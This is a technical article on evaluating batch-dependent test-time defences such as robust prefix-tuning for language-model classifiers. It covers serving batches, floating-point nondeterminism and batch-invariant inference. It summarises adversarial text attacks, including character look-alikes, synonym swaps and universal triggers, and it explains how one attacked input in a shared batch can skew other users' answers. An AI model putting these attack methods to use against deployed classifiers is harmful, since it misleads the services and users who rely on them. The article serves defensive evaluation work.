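# Evaluating batch-dependent defences for language models that must answer one request at a time

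## Test-time defences, batches and single-request serving

Language models can classify text, for instance by marking a review as positive or negative, and people can deliberately alter a text so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers have proposed many defences, some of which adjust the model while it is in use. A few of these calculate the adjustment from a batch, a set of inputs that the model processes together. The answer to one input can then depend on which other inputs are in the batch, or on how many there are.

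Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, describe a defence of this kind for classifiers built on the language model GPT-2-medium. In their main experiments, they filled each batch up to a memory limit on the graphics card. A company that uses the defence to label customer messages may receive a single message at night and have to reply at once, without waiting for a batch to fill. The main experiments did not cover this case. Yang and Liu noted that their loss depends on batch size while a deployed model has to respond in real time, and they repeated part of the evaluation with batches of one, two and four sentences. Against one of their five attacks, the classifier labelled about 86 percent of the attacked sentences correctly with full batches and about 73 percent with batches of one. Against the other four, the difference was small.

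### A language model as a classifier

GPT-2-medium has 345 million parameters. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To classify a sentence, Yang and Liu give the model the sentence, then a question that describes the task, then a marker that closes the question. The question is the same for every sentence. Each category has a one-token name, and the model's prediction for the token after the marker is the answer.

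The model needs some training before it predicts well at that position. Yang and Liu use prefix-tuning, which keeps the model's 345 million parameters fixed and places a short series of trainable vectors (ten in their experiments) before the input at every layer. Training adjusts only these vectors, to raise the probability of the correct label on the training examples. The saved vectors take up about 2 megabytes, compared with 725 for a full copy of the model. Their defence, robust prefix-tuning, fits a new set of vectors for each batch and adds it to the trained ones.

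### Adversarial inputs, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A classifier predicts a label *f(x)* for a text *x*. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as a modified text *x′* that keeps the true label of *x* but for which *f(x′)* differs from *f(x)*. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) also require the change to be small. For images, researchers can limit how far the pixel values move. Text has no such convenient measure, so Ren and colleagues ask that the altered text contain no common misspellings, stay grammatical and keep its meaning.

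An evaluator computes two figures over *n* test inputs with true labels *y*:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_i)=y_i]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Both formulas assume that the output of *f* depends only on the text. This assumption fails for a batch-dependent defence, whose answer to an input can change with the number or content of the other inputs in the batch. Robust accuracy is then not well defined unless the evaluator also states how the batches were formed.

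Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a better attack could lower it, so it is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. Evaluators also assume that the altered text keeps its original label, which is not always true. When Iyyer and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 100 of their machine-generated paraphrases, the raters judged that 18.3 percent were not paraphrases. Some predictions counted as errors under a paraphrase attack may therefore be reasonable readings of a sentence whose meaning has changed.

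### The five attacks

Yang and Liu tested their defence against five attacks. Four are in-sentence attacks, which alter the characters, words or phrasing of each input separately.

- PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, swaps words for synonyms and names for similar names, starting with the swaps that score highest on a mix of damage to the correct label's probability and importance of the original word, until the label flips.
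- VIPER, which Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, introduced, goes through a text character by character and at random replaces some of them with look-alikes, such as the same letter with an accent.
- SCPN, by Iyyer and colleagues, is a neural network that paraphrases a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern.
- TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, presented, finds the words that matter most to the classifier and gives each one the most damaging of five edits: an added space, a missing letter, two swapped letters, a replaced character or a word of similar meaning.
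- The universal trigger, from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, is one short token sequence that causes errors when an attacker places it before many different inputs.

The undefended classifier does badly against all of them. The figures below come from Yang and Liu's tests on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with two labels. Its test set has 1,821 sentences. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

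| Attack | What the attack draws on | Accuracy (%) | Sentences right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.48 | 1,684 |
| PWWS | Output probabilities | 16.64 | 303 |
| VIPER | No knowledge of the model | 1.92 | 35 |
| SCPN | No knowledge of the model | 31.58 | 575 |
| TextBugger | Gradients | 8.84 | 161 |
| Universal trigger | Gradients | 5.05 | 92 |

Against the in-sentence attacks, the defended classifier reaches a robust accuracy of roughly 50 percent on SST-2. This is a large gain over the figures in the table, but it is no better than guessing on the attacked sentences. The defence is worth having only because clean accuracy stays above 92 percent. VIPER does the most harm, even though it uses no knowledge of the model. It can change a great deal of the text and still leave a readable message, because people cope well with look-alike characters. Eger and colleagues found that even when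 VIPER replaced characters at a rate of 80 percent, people recovered at least 93 percent of the original text.

Unlike the other attacks, the universal trigger fills a test batch with repeated text. Yang and Liu searched for one three-token trigger per class, so all attacked test sentences with the same true label begin with the same three tokens. In real traffic, a message with a trigger would more likely arrive among ordinary messages, or alone. Triggers are also easy to use because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, whoever finds one can pass it on to others, who need no access to the model.

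### Static defences and test-time defences

A static defence is complete before deployment. The usual example is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on perturbed inputs and then freeze it. A test-time defence changes the input, the model or some added parameters during use. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides such methods into input purification, which cleans the input before it reaches an unchanged model, and model adaptation, which alters parameters or internal activations. Robust prefix-tuning is a form of model adaptation.

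A test-time defence can adapt its response to each input, but it requires extra computation. Croce and colleagues studied nine such defences for image classifiers and measured inference times 2 to 518 times those of the same model without the defence.

Most test-time defences handle each input alone, so they have no batch problem. One of the nine, proposed by Mao and colleagues in 2021, purifies an image by comparing altered views of it with views of other images. Their paper left unclear where the other images came from, but Croce and colleagues found that the released code takes them from the same batch of attacked images. The original batches held 512 images, which Croce and colleagues cut to 50 to fit the evaluation on one graphics card. When they prepared attacks against the undefended model and tried them on the defended one, they measured a robust accuracy of 63.9 percent, almost the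 same as the 63.83 percent that Mao and colleagues had reported. The tenfold cut made little difference in this test, but the result doesn't extend to a batch of one, where the code would have no other image to compare with. The case also suggests that readers can't always tell from a paper whether a defence depends on the batch.

### Why evaluators batch, and how servers do it

Evaluators use batches because graphics cards are inefficient without them. The NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre card, can perform 312 trillion half-precision operations per second but fetch only about 2 trillion bytes per second from its main memory (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*). It must therefore perform roughly 156 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each model weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per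 token, a multiplication and an addition, so a sentence of 25 tokens yields only about 25 operations per byte. With eight such sentences in a batch, the card fetches each weight once and uses it for 200 tokens, which raises the yield to about 200 operations per byte.

Batch size also matters to evaluators because it can determine how many times a test-time defence runs its optimisation. Robust prefix-tuning runs one optimisation of 5 or 10 steps for each batch, so the SST-2 test set needs 19 optimisations at 100 sentences per batch and 1,821 at one sentence per batch.

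This kind of evaluation is offline, meaning that all the inputs are available before it starts, so the evaluator can choose any batch size. The same approach, often called static batching, works poorly for serving when requests arrive at irregular times, because the first request in a batch may wait indefinitely for the last. Dynamic batching limits the wait. According to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, the server launches a batch when it reaches a target size or when a time window runs out. NVIDIA documents the same rule for its Triton inference server, which sends the batch even if it isn't full once the oldest request has waited for the maximum delay.

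How full the batches get then depends on traffic. If the maximum delay is 5 milliseconds and requests arrive independently at an average of 10 per second, the chance that no other request follows the first within the window is about 95 percent, so nearly every batch holds a single request. At 2,000 requests per second, an average of ten more arrive in the same window. A defence that relies on other requests in the batch would therefore have them at busy times but usually not at night, and an attacker can choose when to send a request.

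Continuous batching suits models that write long replies. A model produces a reply one token at a time, and under static batching a short reply has to wait for the longest one in its batch. Under continuous batching, requests can join and leave between steps, and *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes the resulting batch as a mixture of requests. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) calls continuous batching the standard approach in modern serving systems. A classifier that emits a single label token finishes after one step, so the other requests in its batch cannot change while it runs. A defence that optimises over several steps, however, needs the same inputs to stay together until it finishes, and continuous batching does not ensure this unless engineers add a rule for it.

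In ordinary serving, the other requests in a batch also affect a request, but mostly its speed. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) notes that the amount of interference depends heavily on which requests share the batch. Singh and colleagues list the type of batching among the reasons published speed measurements are hard to compare. Published accuracies for a batch-dependent defence are hard to compare for the same reason.

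### The defence batch and the serving batch

The word "batch" has referred to two things so far, and the rest of the argument depends on the difference. The serving batch is the set of requests the server processes together, while the defence batch is the set of inputs over which the defence computes its loss or statistics. The two are easy to confuse because they are the same in Yang and Liu's experiments.

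The serving batch and the defence batch can differ. Suppose a server runs 32 messages through the graphics card together but gives each message its own extra vectors and its own loss. The serving batch is 32 and the defence batch is one. The loss for one message does not involve the other 31, and the hardware is still well used. If the server instead fits one shared set of vectors to a loss over all 32 messages, the defence batch is also 32, and each sender's answer can depend on the other 31 messages. The load on the graphics card is similar in both cases, so you could not tell from a log of serving batch sizes which one is running.

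A service that must answer each message on its own merits therefore needs a defence batch of one, but it can still process several messages at once. The size of the serving batch can slightly affect the answers, because it may change the order of floating-point operations. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that this flips some answers, though rarely.

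### Three uses of "adaptive"

The literature on this subject uses "adaptive" in three unrelated senses. Yang and Liu call a batch size adaptive when the number of sentences varies to fill the available memory. Croce and colleagues call a defence adaptive when it changes something during use, and an attack adaptive when the attacker has tuned it to the defence. An "adaptive evaluation" of a defence could therefore mean several things, and the difference matters because a defence may do well with full batches and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

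Here, "adaptive batching" means filling each batch up to a memory or token budget. The term "test-time defence" replaces "adaptive defence", and "defence-aware attack" replaces "adaptive attack". A "transfer attack", by contrast, is one that the attacker prepares against the undefended model and then tries on the defended one.

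## How a loss computed over a batch ties each answer to the other inputs

In an ordinary language-model classifier, the sentences in a batch do not affect one another. GPT-2-medium is a dense model, which means every token passes through all of its weights. According to *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), one user's data essentially cannot change another user's output in such a model. Apart from small rounding effects, any dependence between inputs in the defended classifier must therefore come from the defence. Robust prefix-tuning creates this dependence by fitting a single extra prefix to a loss over the whole batch.

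### Recording what correct activations look like

Yang and Liu first train the prefix and freeze it along with the model. They then record the model's activations on inputs that it labels correctly. Activations are the vectors that each layer computes for each token (1,024 numbers per vector in GPT-2-medium). In one of their examples, the model reads the review "Remember it ." with the fixed question "is this review negative or positive ?" and labels it positive. If an attacker replaces the first *m* of "Remember" with a *k*, the label changes to negative. The question and the closing marker are the same both times, but the activations differ. The defence uses the activations for the closing marker, where the model predicts the label.

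For each layer, the activations of the correctly classified training examples form a matrix with one row per example. Yang and Liu subtract the mean row from every row and apply principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They keep the first *p* directions. If the rows of a matrix *V* are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the rest, then

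$$Q=V^{\top}V$$

is a projection. For an activation *h*, written as a row, *hQ* is the part that lies along the kept directions. The rest is *h*(*I* − *Q*), where *I* is the identity matrix. Call this the remainder.

The defence assumes that activations behind correct answers lie close to a low-dimensional surface and that attacked text pushes them off it, so a long remainder suggests an attack. A closed-loop control defence for image classifiers, one of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested, makes a similar assumption. The assumption is plausible but could fail in two ways. An unusual sentence may have a long remainder and still get the right label, and an attack that moves the activation only along the kept directions does not change the remainder.

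### Fitting the extra prefix

During use, Yang and Liu add the extra prefix to the trained one, position by position. Yang and Liu start it at zero, so before the first optimiser step the defended classifier is identical to the undefended one. They then take 5 or 10 steps to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\sum_{j=0}^{2}\left\lVert H^{(j)}\left(I-Q^{(j)}\right)\right\rVert$$

*ψ* stands for all the numbers in the extra prefix. *H* has one row for each input in the batch, containing that input's activation at the closing marker in layer *j*. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The defence doesn't use the true labels of the test inputs, so it can run on live traffic. After the last step, the model predicts the labels using the sum of the two prefixes.

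The sum runs over the bottom three of the model's 24 layers. Activations there cannot depend on prefix vectors that enter at higher layers, so those vectors receive no gradient and stay at zero. The defence therefore corrects activations low in the model, and the layers above work with the corrected activations. Yang and Liu found an effect at the top layer too. In an example with character-level edits, the defended model's top layer spread its attention evenly over the tokens, whereas the edits had disturbed the undefended model's attention. They caution that attention is not a very reliable explanation of a model's behaviour.

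When the batch has more than one input, Yang and Liu replace *H* in the loss with a centred version. With *m* inputs in the batch and **1** a column of *m* ones, it is

$$\tilde H=H-\frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}H$$

This subtracts the batch's mean activation from every row. They give the purpose as reducing randomness among the test samples.

### The two links between inputs

All inputs in the batch share one extra prefix. The gradient shows how this ties them together. For a single layer with a nonzero loss, write *rᵢ* for the remainder of input *i*. Then

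$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\psi}=\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i\cdot\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial\psi}$$

Each input contributes one term to the loss, and the optimiser reduces the total. Inputs with long remainders tend to contribute more. An ordinary customer message that shares a batch with several attacked ones therefore gets a correction that mostly suits the attacked ones. Its own remainder may be close to zero, and then it has almost no effect on the extra prefix the model uses to classify it.

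Centring also links the inputs through the batch mean. The formula for the gradient stays the same, because the centred remainders sum to zero and so cancel the term from the derivative of the mean. But each remainder *rᵢ* is now computed from *hᵢ* minus the batch mean, so changing one message changes the remainders of all the others and the direction in which the optimiser pushes them.

Centring affects only the loss. The model predicts the labels from the uncentred activations, so other inputs can influence an answer only through the extra prefix. With no optimiser steps, the answer would not depend on the other inputs.

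### Why centring fails for a single input

Suppose the batch holds one input with activation *h*. The mean of one row is the row itself, so

$$\tilde H=h-h=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\lVert 0\,(I-Q)\rVert=0$$

This is true for every value of *ψ*, because the mean moves with the activation. The loss is therefore constant and its gradient is zero, so the extra prefix stays at its initial value of zero. The service would run all the optimiser steps and return the undefended classifier's answer.

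Yang and Liu avoid this by centring only when the batch has more than one input. With a single input, they minimise the length of the plain remainder *h*(*I* − *Q*). The defence therefore has a different objective at batch size one than at batch size two or 100, so a comparison between them varies both the objective and the number of inputs that share the extra prefix.

The centred loss fails for the same reason if an engineer fills the batch with copies of the one request. All *m* rows then equal *h*, so their mean is *h* and every centred row is zero. In practice, rounding may leave tiny differences between the copies, and an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, could turn these into real but meaningless steps.

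The problem doesn't vanish as soon as a second input arrives. With two inputs, the centred rows are always equal and opposite, and the loss for one layer reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left\lVert (h_1-h_2)(I-Q)\right\rVert$$

This measures how far apart the two inputs are outside the kept directions and contains no information about whether either is close to the training activations. In general, for a batch of *m* independent inputs from the same source, centring on the batch mean multiplies the expected squared length of each remainder by 1 − 1/*m*, compared with centring on the source's true mean. This factor is 0 for one input, 0.5 for two, 0.75 for four and 0.99 for 100.

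Even in a large batch, the centred loss does not change when all the inputs are displaced by the same vector, because this shifts the mean by that vector too and subtracting the mean removes it. The defence still does better against universal triggers with full batches than with batches of one, although the attacked sentences share the trigger's tokens and so might be displaced in similar ways. Either a trigger's effect must vary enough between inputs to change the centred loss, or the uncentred loss must have a weakness that matters more.

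### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have two coordinates, there is a single layer, and *Q* keeps the first coordinate, so the remainder is the second. Two requests arrive together, with activations (3, 2) and (1, 4). Their mean is (2, 3), so centring them gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Removing the first coordinates leaves −1 and 1, and the loss is √(1 + 1) = √2.

The table shows what happens to the request (3, 2) in a batch with different inputs, alone, and with a static mean of (2, 1), which is computed in advance from training data.

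| Defence batch | Mean subtracted | Remainders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) and (1, 4) | Batch mean (2, 3) | −1 and 1 | √2 |
| (3, 2) and (5, 0) | Batch mean (4, 1) | 1 and −1 | √2 |
| (3, 2) and (1, 2) | Batch mean (2, 2) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2) twice | Batch mean (3, 2) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2) alone | Batch mean (3, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2) alone | None | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 2) alone | Static mean (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

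The loss is the same in the first two rows, but the remainder of (3, 2) has the opposite sign. The loss therefore pushes (3, 2) in opposite directions depending on the other request in the batch. With (1, 4), the loss falls if the second coordinate of (3, 2) rises towards 3, while with (5, 0) it falls if that coordinate drops towards 1. With (1, 2), the loss does not push (3, 2) at all, although the two requests are different.

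In this example, an extra prefix that moved both activations by the same amount could lower the uncentred loss but would leave the centred loss at √2. To lower the centred loss, the prefix must act differently on the two inputs and bring their second coordinates closer together.

### Where the subspace lies

The three versions of the loss have a common form. For each input, they measure the length of

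$$(h-c)(I-Q)$$

where *c* is the batch mean, zero or the static mean. Geometrically, this is the distance from *h* to a flat surface that passes through the point *c* and runs along the kept directions. The choice of *c* doesn't tilt the surface, but it does decide where the surface lies.

Yang and Liu fitted *Q* to training activations after subtracting the mean. The PCA therefore describes how correct activations vary around the training mean, and the fitted surface passes through that mean. At batch size one, the uncentred loss instead measures distance from a parallel surface through the origin. Yang and Liu do not discuss this, but it follows from the equations.

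In the example, suppose the training mean is (2, 1), so that correct activations cluster around the horizontal line at height 1. The request (3, 2) lies 1 above this line, but its uncentred loss is 2 because the loss measures height above zero. Bringing the request down to the line would still leave a loss of 1, so the optimiser would move it further down. A typical training activation at (2, 1) also has an uncentred loss of 1, so the defence would move it too, even though it needs no correction.

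How much harm this misplacement does depends on the size of the training mean's component outside the kept directions. If that component is small, the two surfaces nearly coincide. The optimiser also stops after a few steps, which limits how far it can overshoot. Batches of one reduce accuracy only slightly against four of the five attacks, so the misplacement cannot be disastrous in general. A static mean would return the surface to its position in the training data and give each input a reference point that doesn't depend on the batch. Inputs would still affect each other through the shared extra prefix unless each had its own.

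### Four routes of dependence

Robust prefix-tuning links the answers in a batch through shared parameters and batch statistics, which also occur in many other methods. A method can also link answers by comparing the members of a batch with one another or by carrying information over from earlier requests. Much of the evidence comes from test-time adaptation, which updates a model during use to cope with changed conditions, such as fog in photographs, and is usually not designed to resist attacks.

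Any method that fits one set of parameters to several inputs creates shared-parameter dependence, whatever its loss. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that a malicious input can alter the updated parameters and so cause errors on other people's inputs. Designers may still accept this dependence because adapting batch by batch makes the optimisation more stable, as *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) notes for its image-classifier defence. That defence adjusts the model during use to move its predictions away from the boundaries between classes. A service that fits parameters to each input separately gives up the added stability.

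Batch statistics are most familiar from batch normalisation, a layer in many image classifiers that subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Both values normally come from training data, but many adaptation methods compute them from the test batch instead. Wu and colleagues trace how a change to one image then spreads through the statistics, layer by layer, to the outputs for the others. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds that a few samples give poor estimates of the mean and variance, and that a single pair of values works poorly when the batch mixes inputs from several sources. The second problem would remain in a large batch. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a batch size of 200 is common on the CIFAR-C datasets of corrupted images, and calls reliance on batch size during use unrealistic.

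GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which takes its statistics from one token's own activations and so creates no link between inputs. But a text classifier can acquire batch statistics in other ways. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, correct a language model's bias towards certain labels by averaging each label's score over a batch of *M* inputs and subtracting the average:

$$\text{corrected score}_y(x_i)=s_y(x_i)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}s_y(x_k)$$

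The model then picks the label with the highest corrected score. With one input, the average equals the score, so every corrected score is zero and all the labels tie. The same cancellation in robust prefix-tuning would leave the undefended answer, but here the result is worse because the subtraction removes the answer itself. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten unlabelled inputs were enough for strong performance.

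The image defence by Mao and colleagues compares each input with others in the batch, so its answer for one input depends on the others. Croce and colleagues remark that working on a batch in this way can weaken both the defence and the attack. Answers can also depend on the batch in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) examines models in which each subnetwork accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, with places filled in input order. An input late in the batch can then be shut out of the subnetwork it would otherwise use because earlier inputs have filled it. This happens even without a defence, so an evaluator working with such a model has to separate the model's effect from the defence's.

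State carried from earlier requests can tie answers together even when the defence batch is one. Zhou and colleagues offer a version of their method with a running average over all batches so far, and *RBCorr* (2026) describes the update as including the current batch. Suppose requests come one at a time. The first still cancels to zero. For the second, the average is half its own score and half the first one's, so the corrected score is

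$$s_y(x_2)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_y(x_1)+s_y(x_2)\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_y(x_2)-s_y(x_1)\right)$$

The second customer's label depends entirely on a comparison with the first customer's message. Each request has less influence as more arrive, but the order of arrival matters early on.

Other methods keep more than an average. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) presents a defence for language models that detects jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and trains the model on the ones it finds. One user's prompt can therefore change how the model responds to the next user. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) proposes an adaptation method for image classifiers that takes fixed targets from the original model, so it needs no batch statistics. The method had the highest mean accuracy at batch size one in all sixteen settings tested. It also keeps one earlier input per predicted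 class in memory, to limit changes to classes that have not appeared recently, and resets the model if its answers on these inputs show that it has collapsed. An evaluator who sent each test input to a fresh copy of the model would miss the effects of this memory. Robust prefix-tuning has no such memory, because it fits a new extra prefix for every batch.

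## Checking whether a defence depends on the batch

An evaluator can check for batch dependence by reading the defence's code and then running the same input in different batches. Reading the code is quick and shows which runs matter most. The runs are still necessary because the dependence may come from the server or from a library the evaluator hasn't read.

### Reading the code

Code for a classifier usually stores a batch as an array with one row per input. Any operation that combines values from different rows, such as a sum, mean, maximum, ranking or norm, can make the answer for one input depend on the others. Robust prefix-tuning does this twice, when it centres by subtracting the batch mean and when its loss takes a norm over the whole activation matrix. Other such operations are easier to miss. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that some 8-bit number formats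 use one scaling factor across the batch. A request with unusually large activations can then make the server round all the others more coarsely.

The evaluator should next look at the parameters that the defence adjusts during use. If their array has no axis for the inputs, every input in the batch shares them. Separate parameters don't guarantee independence, though. Suppose an engineer gave each input *i* its own extra prefix *ψᵢ* but kept the single norm over the batch. For one layer, without centring, the gradient for that prefix would be

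$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\psi_i}=\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}}\,r_i\cdot\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial\psi_i}$$

The loss in the denominator contains the remainders of all the inputs, so an attacked message with a long remainder would shrink the gradient for an ordinary message in the same batch. Summing a separate norm for each input would remove this link. Stopping rules and gradient clipping can create a similar link if they use the batch's total loss or total gradient.

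Anything that persists between calls is also worth checking, such as a running average, a store of past examples or an optimiser that is never reset. Two widely used serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, can also cache vectors from one request and reuse them for a later request that starts with the same tokens. In robust prefix-tuning, those vectors depend on the extra prefix, so reusing them would carry one batch's correction into the next.

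A defence that adds random noise can also depend on the batch. It may draw the noise for the whole batch at once, in which case the noise an input receives depends on its row. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a 2025 LMSYS post by SGLang's developers, addresses the same problem in text generation by having the server derive each request's noise from that request's own seed.

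### Running one input in different batches

The evaluator picks some clean and some attacked inputs and runs each one through the defence under the conditions in the table. The middle column applies only if the change is too large to be rounding error. The last column follows from the equations for robust prefix-tuning.

| Run | What a change in the answer reveals | Expected for robust prefix-tuning |
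|---|---|---|
| Alone, several times | Randomness in the defence or the hardware routines | No change |
| With copies of itself | The number of inputs matters, even without other text | Undefended answer |
| With two different sets of clean neighbours | The content of other inputs matters | Scores differ between the sets |
| With attacked neighbours | One sender can affect another's answer | Scores differ again |
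| In another row of the same batch | Order matters | No change |
| Alone, after different earlier requests | The system carries state between calls | No change |

Recording every label's score is better than recording only the chosen label, because a neighbour may shift a score from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the label. The same shift would change the label of a less clear-cut message.

The repeated lone runs come first because their outputs can differ for reasons unrelated to batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly through the model Qwen3-8B at batch size one on an NVIDIA H100, always choosing the most probable token. With the default attention routine, the runs produced different texts. At one step, a token's score was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, which reversed the order of two candidates. The outputs became identical once they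 switched that routine off. Without the repeated runs, an evaluator could have wrongly attributed the differences to other requests in the batch.

Filling a batch with copies of one input makes it possible to test the effect of batch size separately from the effect of the inputs' content. With *m* copies and no centring, the norm in robust prefix-tuning and its gradient are both √*m* times their values for a single copy. Plain gradient descent would therefore take steps four times as long with 16 copies, whereas Adam would largely cancel the factor. With centring, the loss is zero and the defence does nothing.

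Running a message alone and then with neighbours changes both the number of inputs and the text in the batch. In Yang and Liu's method, it also switches the loss from the uncentred to the centred version. The table therefore specifies two sets of clean neighbours. If both sets have the same number of sentences, padded to the same length, only the content differs. The evaluator can then replace the neighbours one at a time with attacked sentences and see whether a clean message loses its correct label.

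Moving the input to another row should not affect robust prefix-tuning, because row order doesn't change a mean or a norm. Row order can matter in mixture-of-experts models that fill limited places in input order. To test for state carried between requests, the evaluator restarts the program and sends the chosen input, then restarts the program again and sends other requests before the same input. Batch calibration with a running average would fail this test, because it compares each new score with earlier ones.

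Xin and colleagues ran a similar but stricter set of 26 comparisons on ordinary models. Two repeated the same batch, fourteen changed the other requests in the batch, four moved the request to another row, and six changed how much of the request the server could read from its cache. A comparison passed only if the probabilities of the first 16 output tokens matched to the last bit. Under SGLang's standard settings, Llama-3.1-70B failed 9 of the 26 and Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 5. Neither model had a defence, so a failed comparison is not enough to show that a defence depends on the batch.

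### Why an undefended model can change its answer

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a label's score is the sum of 1.00 and four terms of 0.004. If the computer starts from 1.00 and adds the small terms one at a time, each addition gives 1.004, which it rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the small terms first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02. The order therefore determines whether the label beats a rival scoring 1.01.

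The order of additions depends on the batch because of how graphics cards divide their work. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the card, such as a matrix multiplication. With many inputs, each processor core can compute whole sums. With few inputs, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, demonstrates the effect with a single matrix multiplication. The first row of the result differs depending on whether the card computes it alone or with 2,047 other rows, although the other rows are mathematically irrelevant to it.

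Thinking Machines Lab argues that such differences usually arise because the batch size changes with the load on the server. Many people had blamed parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but according to the lab, the operations in an ordinary run of a language model give the same result every time for the same batch. The unstable attention routine that Qi and colleagues found is an exception, but running the same request alone several times would expose it.

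To see how much the output could vary, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times, again choosing the most probable token at each step. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City". When the lab used kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

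Most of the variety among the eighty texts comes from the length of the output, because once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to requests run alone and under ordinary load. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and few or none matched directly after it. A classifier that emits one token has only one chance to diverge. Even in longer tasks, the final answer changes less often than the wording. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server solving 1,319 school mathematics problems, the text from Qwen3-30B-A3B changed on 790 of them and its final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16.

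Robust prefix-tuning is somewhat more exposed to rounding effects than a plain classifier, because each optimiser step starts from the rounded result of the last. Small differences could grow from step to step, so the evaluator has to measure these effects in the defended system too.

### Batch-invariant execution and what it costs

SGLang and vLLM both now offer a mode in which a request's numerical result doesn't depend on the serving batch. In SGLang it is a launch option that supports several attention routines, with some limits on caching, according to the documentation page *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM's mode, described in *Batch Invariance*, is still in beta in late 2026. It works on NVIDIA cards from the A100's generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The vLLM developers list many models on which they have validated it, but GPT-2 is not among them.

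The mode slows the server down, but the size of the slowdown varies greatly between tests. Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short requests with standard vLLM and 42 seconds with its improved invariant version. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34 percent in SGLang and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues looked at a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. Turning the mode on for that request slowed all eleven, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

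Xin and colleagues report the newest figures, which are higher still. SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard time per output token, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times. In some of their runs the queue kept growing, which exaggerates the difference. Their own system keeps the fast kernels but fixes the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time when they tuned it to the load.

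A server can also get reproducible results from ordinary kernels if it keeps the shape of the batch fixed. Qi and colleagues pad every request in a group to the same width and keep the number of rows constant, so the kernels add in the same order whatever the other requests contain. The protected request's outputs stayed identical to the last bit when its neighbours changed. With ordinary padding, where the width depends on the longest request, only about 53 percent of the output pairs they compared agreed. Fixing the shape added less than one percent to the response time of standard batching in PyTorch. *CoRun* (2026) takes a related approach and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

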